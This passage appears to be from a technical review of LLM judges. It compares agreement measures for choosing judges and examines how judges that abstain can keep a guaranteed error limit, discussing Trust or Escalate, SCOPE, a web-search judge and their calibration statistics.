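The experiments then compared agreement measures as ways of choosing the best judge. Guerdan and colleagues selected the judge that scored best on each measure and looked at how it performed on two practical tasks. The tasks were to match people's decisions about which outputs to block and to estimate what share of outputs have a property such as toxicity.

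In the published version, which covers nine models, Guerdan and colleagues report that judges selected using forced-label measures performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets. For the fluency of summaries, one forced-label measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of the share of fluent summaries. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the estimate's error.

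Forced-label measures that reduce each case to its most common label, including raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, were unreliable even when β was small for people. A forced-label measure that compares how often people and the judge gave each label did nearly as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. If only forced labels are available, it therefore helps to keep all the votes on a case, not just the most common label.

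The toxicity example in the earlier version of the paper shows how much can depend on β. The researchers took 200 online comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators had called toxic, and five judges rated them. The table shows how often the chosen judge made the same decision as people when a comment counted as toxic if at least half of raters would accept that label:

| Assumed β for people | Judge with the best raw agreement | Judge with the best kappa | Judge with the best response-set score | Best of the five judges |
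|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet always ranks first by raw agreement and Mistral Large always ranks first by kappa, because neither measure depends on β. Claude is the best judge when β is at most 0.2. Mistral Small is the best at 0.3 and 0.4, although it was right on only 6% of comments when β was zero.

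This reversal is weak evidence about Mistral Small's ability to recognise toxicity. The published errors imply that it flagged at least 94% of the comments. People would flag at most 6% of them when β is zero, so the judge is almost always wrong, and at least 93% when β is 0.4, so it is almost always right. The sample contains only disputed comments, and a modest change in β moves most of them across the 50% line. The reversal would probably be much smaller in a sample with many clear cases.

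In the same example, the proposed measure selected Mistral Small when β was 0.2 or below, and did worse than both raw agreement and kappa. A judge scores well on this measure by matching the shares of people who accept each label, while the practical task depends only on whether a share is above or below 50%. Response sets did better on average across the 11 tasks, but an analyst who knows the final decision rule can test the judge on that rule directly.

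The main gap in the evidence is that Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets, because the data sets contained only forced labels from people. They assumed values of β within the range they had measured for the judges and used the same value for every case in a task. People may resolve doubts more or less consistently than that. The experiments show that using forced labels can lead to choosing the wrong judge, but not how often this happens with real annotators.

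In the simulations, collecting both forced labels and response sets on only 100 cases was enough to estimate how raters choose between reasonable labels. Using this estimate to correct the remaining forced labels worked almost as well as having response sets for every case. The correction assumes that raters who accept the same labels choose between them in the same way. Marking every reasonable label may also take annotators more effort than choosing one.

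Whether a forced verdict is a sensible standard depends on the type of case. An A/B test with a significant difference has a winner, so a judge's forced prediction is right or wrong. The 3,662 tied pairs in the best-of-N study also had a preferred answer according to the reference, because Landesberg's count excludes pairs on which the reference was tied too. When two answers are equally good, or a criterion can be read in two ways, a forced verdict may show only which label the rater defaults to. Measuring accuracy on such verdicts would penalise a judge for choosing one reasonable label when the human chose the other.

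Response sets allow these cases to be scored without forcing a verdict. If the human accepts both "yes" and "no", the squared difference is 0 when the judge also accepts both and 1 when the judge accepts only "yes". If the human accepts only "no" and the judge only "yes", the squared difference is 2. Committing to one label on an ambiguous case is therefore penalized half as much as contradicting a clear human label. A decisive-only metric would ignore the first two situations, and accuracy on forced verdicts could count either as an error.

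The recommended first step is to add, where possible, a label such as "maybe" or "tie" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. With two substantive answers, the three labels then carry the same information as response sets, and dropping the third label loses that information. This works only if the label has a single meaning, so a rater who lacks the evidence to decide needs a separate label such as "cannot assess".

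## Judges that abstain under a guaranteed error limit

Some systems pursue a high decisive-only score on purpose. The user names the largest error rate they will accept, and the judge abstains as often as necessary to keep its verdicts within that limit. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, brought this idea from image classifiers to LLM judges that compare two answers. With an error limit of 10%, their guarantee is:

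P(judge agrees with the human majority, given that it issues a verdict) ≥ 0.90

The guarantee has a confidence level because the analyst sets the judge's threshold using a sample of human-labelled cases (the calibration data), and an unlucky sample can make the judge's error rate look lower than it is. At 95% confidence, at most one sample in twenty would lead to a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the limit.

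### Setting the threshold

Taking the lowest confidence threshold that keeps the error rate on the calibration data below the limit does not guarantee that the error rate on new data will also be below it. Jung and colleagues tried this method with GPT-4 on pairs of summaries, aiming for 90% agreement, and the judge met the target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data. If a threshold is chosen so that the error rate is just under the limit on one sample, the error rate on the next sample is about as likely to be over the limit as under it.

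Their own method uses an exact binomial upper limit instead of the observed error rate. Suppose the judge accepts 100 calibration cases at some threshold and gets 5 wrong. The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 10.2%, the error rate at which the judge would make 5 or fewer errors in 100 cases only 5% of the time. The threshold therefore fails a 10% target, even though the observed error rate is 5%. With 4 errors, the upper limit is 8.9% and the threshold passes.

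Even a judge that makes no errors needs at least 29 accepted cases to meet a 10% error limit with 95% confidence, and at least 59 to meet a 5% limit.

The analyst also has to test many thresholds without selecting one that passed by luck. Jung and colleagues start with the strictest, lower it step by step, and stop at the first threshold that fails. This procedure can select a threshold that is truly too lenient only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. No further correction is needed if the analyst fixes the list in advance. The first threshold on the list must accept enough cases, or the search ends immediately.

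### Estimating confidence and escalating

Any confidence score can support the guarantee, but a poor one leads to many abstentions. Jung and colleagues found that judges' own probabilities were too high, so they simulated a group of annotators. They prompted the judge five times, each time with five examples of one annotator's past choices, and averaged the resulting probabilities. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

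For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this reduced the calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. Examples with random labels gave 0.113 and 0.705, so most of the gain seems to come from averaging over several prompts with examples, whatever preferences the examples contain. On the summaries, real labels mattered more for AUROC, which was 0.731 without simulation, 0.734 with random labels and 0.755 with real ones.

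In the complete system, Mistral-7B, a small open model, judges each case first. If its confidence is too low, the case goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then to GPT-4-turbo, and the system abstains if none of them is confident enough. The analyst calibrates each judge's confidence threshold only on cases that the earlier judges left undecided. Any of the three thresholds could by chance allow too many errors, so the permitted 10% chance of failure is split equally among the judges. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' error rates, so it stays within the limit if all three of those rates do.

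| Data | Target agreement | Coverage | Splits that met the target | Verdicts from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% |
| Auto-J (chat answers) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 28.9% |

Without abstention, GPT-4 agreed with people on 77.8% of the Chatbot Arena cases and 63.2% of the Auto-J cases. These models are long out of date, but the calibration method doesn't depend on them.

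The savings are smaller than they appear in the last column, because simulating five annotators takes five calls per judge. On Chatbot Arena, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. With a single simulated annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, extended the approach to choosing the best of up to 20 answers. They report that, with ten answers, a single threshold met an 81% target in only 48% to 79% of splits, not the guaranteed 90%. Their solution first narrows the answers to a shortlist that probably contains the human's favourite, then picks one or abstains. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the best version covered 64% to 72% of cases and met the target in at least 95% of splits.

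The proposed explanation for the failures is that confidence scores no longer rise steadily with accuracy when there are many answers. But the step-by-step search doesn't need this property to stay within the limit. If accuracy dips at a strict threshold, the search stops early and loses coverage. The published figures also conflict. For Llama-3-8B on Chatbot Arena, one single-threshold version averaged 74% agreement, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points across splits, yet reportedly reached 81% in 47.6% of them. With that mean and standard deviation, it could have reached 81% in at most about 13% of splits.

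### Searching the web before abstaining

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) presents a system with two uncertainty thresholds for judging whether answers to factual questions are correct. The judge first uses only its own knowledge and issues a verdict if its uncertainty is below the first threshold. Otherwise, it receives the top three web search results and judges again. If its uncertainty is then above the second threshold, it abstains.

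The experiments covered all 32 combinations of four question sets, four small open judges and answers from two models. In every combination, the average error rate over 100 random splits stayed within the limit. The guarantee is stricter, because it concerns how often a single split exceeds the limit. Coverage ranged from zero to 100%. At a 5% limit, no combination covered more than 21% of cases, and most covered 5% or less.

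At a 20% limit, the search step raised the coverage of the judge Qwen3-8B from 7% to 82% on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Abstention contributed little to this result, because with search results the judge's error rate was only 21% before it abstained on any cases. On PopQA, which asks about less well-known subjects, its error rate was 12%, so it could meet the limit without abstaining.

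The gain may not come entirely from the retrieved pages either. In a control experiment, the judge received the second prompt without search results. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, coverage at the 20% error limit was 5% with the first prompt alone, 57% with the empty second prompt and 74% with real results. Three quarters of the gain therefore came without any evidence from the web. The paper's text doesn't account for this result, stating that the controls without retrieval reached at most 7%. The paper doesn't report the same control for NQ-Open.

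### The cost of trying many thresholds

These coverage figures also lack the promised 95% guarantee. The search for the best pair of thresholds tries every combination of uncertainty values in the calibration data, which can mean a million pairs for 1,000 calibration cases. The binomial limit is reliable for any one pair chosen in advance, but the best of a million pairs may have come out best by chance.

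Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this and test a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of pairs. With a million pairs, a judge that makes no errors needs 76 accepted cases instead of 14 to meet a 20% limit, and 328 instead of 59 to meet a 5% limit. The table shows the coverage of Qwen3-8B without and with the correction:

| Error limit | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
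|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 10% | 63% → 1% | 2% → 0% | 87% → 0% | 4% → 0% |
| 15% | 91% → 64% | 24% → 0% | 100% → 93% | 49% → 0% |
| 20% | 100% → 93% | 82% → 5% | 100% → 100% | 74% → 30% |
| 25% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 80% | 100% → 100% | 96% → 72% |

The 82% on NQ-Open falls to 5%. The correction is stricter than necessary, as the paper argues, because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same cases. An analyst could avoid it by choosing the pair on one half of the calibration data and computing the binomial limit on the other half. This leaves only one pair to test, but on a smaller sample.

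More calibration data helps too. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) studies a related guarantee on the average error and shows that the possible excess over the limit is proportional to √(log m / n), for m candidate thresholds and n calibration cases. Using four times as many cases halves this term, while going from 100 candidate thresholds to a million multiplies it by only 1.7.

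### A limit that holds only on average

The same three researchers offer a weaker guarantee in exchange for more coverage. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, aim to keep the error rate within the limit on average over all the calibration sets an analyst might have drawn. Their rule for pairwise judges accepts a threshold if:

errors + 1 ≤ error limit × accepted cases

With 100 accepted cases and a 10% limit, this allows 9 errors, while the binomial method at 95% confidence allows 4. The error rate after a single calibration can easily exceed the limit. For Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically as a judge, the error rate on MT-Bench averaged 9.8% across splits, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so it was probably above 10% in nearly half of them.

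SCOPE measures confidence by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the two probabilities the judge gives each answer. If the judge gives 90% to whichever answer comes first, each answer averages 50%, and SCOPE treats the verdict as maximally uncertain. It therefore tends to abstain when swapping the answers flips the verdict.

On MT-Bench with a 10% error limit, SCOPE covered 25% to 54% of cases for four open judges, while *Trust or Escalate* covered 17% to 23%. This comparison favours SCOPE for reasons other than its confidence score. SCOPE's guarantee is weaker, and the researchers ran *Trust or Escalate* without its cascade. They also measured its confidence with vote counts, which allow only three values, instead of averaged probabilities.

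The proof of the weaker guarantee also has a gap. It assumes that the calibration cases and a new case remain interchangeable after the analyst sets the threshold, even though the threshold was chosen to suit the calibration cases. Suppose a judge is wrong on 30% of cases and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. It still has a 2.8% chance of being right on all ten of its most confident calibration cases, which is enough for the rule to accept a threshold. Whenever the rule accepts a threshold, the judge's verdicts on new cases will be wrong 30% of the time on average, not 10%.

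*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) proves a corrected version for classifiers that abstain. The correction adds a term that depends on how far the threshold moves when the analyst removes one calibration case. For an image classifier with 1,000 calibration cases, the estimated term was only 0.006. The gap therefore probably matters little when confidence is informative. SCOPE's average error rates in its main experiments, between 9.7% and 9.9%, are consistent with this.

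### Which cases the limit covers

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same population as the calibration data. Random splits of one data set satisfy this automatically, so the success rates above mainly confirm the mathematics. When Badshah and colleagues calibrated SCOPE on RewardBench with a 10% error limit and applied it to the harder MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, error rates were 15% to 20%. Thresholds from the harder benchmarks gave error rates of only 4% to 7% on RewardBench, but reduced coverage.

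Smaller changes had less effect. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from another. Their cascade still met its target in more than 90% of splits, although coverage at the 85% target was 55.4% instead of 63.2%. The web-search system also stayed within its limits on average when its developers repeated the searches three months later, even though more than half the pages in the results had changed.

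The limit does not apply to cases on which the judge abstains. On the summaries, coverage was 55.7% and agreement was 90%, so a judge forced to decide every case could agree with people anywhere from 50% to 94% of the time. Jung and colleagues checked whether people also found the abstained cases harder by collecting three to five labels for each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs where the system abstained, and 90.2% on the others. Random votes would give about 69% to 75%, so people still had real preferences on many of the abstained pairs.

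The limit applies to the average error rate across accepted cases, so many safe verdicts can offset a few risky ones. Chow's rule instead limits the error probability of each accepted case. For example, if 80% of accepted cases are easy, with a 5% error rate, and 20% are legal questions, with a 30% error rate, the judge meets a 10% limit exactly.

The same can happen with labels. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents know when not to act, compared a judge with a human majority on 200 responses. They disagreed on four, and in all four the judge wrongly decided that the agent had abstained. The 95% upper limit on the overall error rate is about 4.5%. But only about a third of the responses counted as abstentions, and the upper limit for the judge's "abstained" verdicts alone is roughly 13%. The data therefore support a 10% error limit for all verdicts together, but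 not for this label.

A judge can meet the error limit with a kappa of zero. Suppose it answers "yes" to all 200 cases it accepts, and people answer "yes" to 190 of them. Its error rate is 5%, with a 95% upper confidence bound below 8.5%, so it meets a 10% limit. Chance agreement is also 95%, which makes kappa zero and macro F1 0.49. The unanimous verdicts in the held-out A/B tests had a similar problem. This problem is less of a concern in pairwise comparisons if the analyst randomises which answer comes first, because A and B are then about equally common.

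### Ties and contested labels in the calibration data

None of the three systems has a label for undecidable cases. SCOPE removed all ties before sampling 2,000 pairs from each benchmark, citing *Trust or Escalate* as precedent. *Trust or Escalate* used prompts that offer only A or B, and tested its confidence measure on pairs without ties, except on Auto-J, where the human labels include ties. The paper suggests that these ties may explain GPT-4's low agreement on Auto-J. The web-search system labels every answer correct or incorrect, and its prompt instructs the judge to use its best judgment if the search results are inconclusive.

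If ties are removed from the calibration data, the guarantee covers only pairs on which people have a preference, and nobody knows in advance which pairs those are. Suppose 20 of 100 new pairs are ties, and the judge issues a verdict on 6 of them and on 48 of the other 80. If 10% of those 48 verdicts are wrong, about 43 of all 54 verdicts (80%) match the human label, even though the system meets its 10% error limit on pairs without ties. The limit doesn't count the six verdicts on ties, which are all overcommitments, though whether they are harmful depends on how they are used.

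Another problem is that annotators may disagree about the correct label. For the summaries, Jung and colleagues compare the judge with the majority of several annotators, so a 3–2 vote counts as much as a unanimous one. Chatbot Arena and Auto-J have only one human label per pair, so the guarantee there covers agreement with one person, who may be in the minority.

Random mistakes in the calibration labels make the system abstain more often. In SCOPE's tests, flipping 5% of these labels at random cut the coverage of Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench from 55% to 15%, and its true error rate from 9.9% to 5.3%. Flipping 10% cut coverage to 2%. Most accepted verdicts are right, so a random flip usually makes a right verdict look wrong. Mistakes that the annotators and the judge share have the opposite effect. If both favour longer answers regardless of quality, calibration counts their shared errors as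 agreement, and the error limit does not restrict those errors.

In the web-search study, the reference labels came from another small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared each answer with a list of accepted answers. With these labels, the judge Qwen3-14B had 81% coverage on NQ-Open at a 20% error limit. With labels that required an exact text match to an accepted answer, coverage fell to 11%, because correct answers in different words counted as incorrect and the judge seemed to make more errors.
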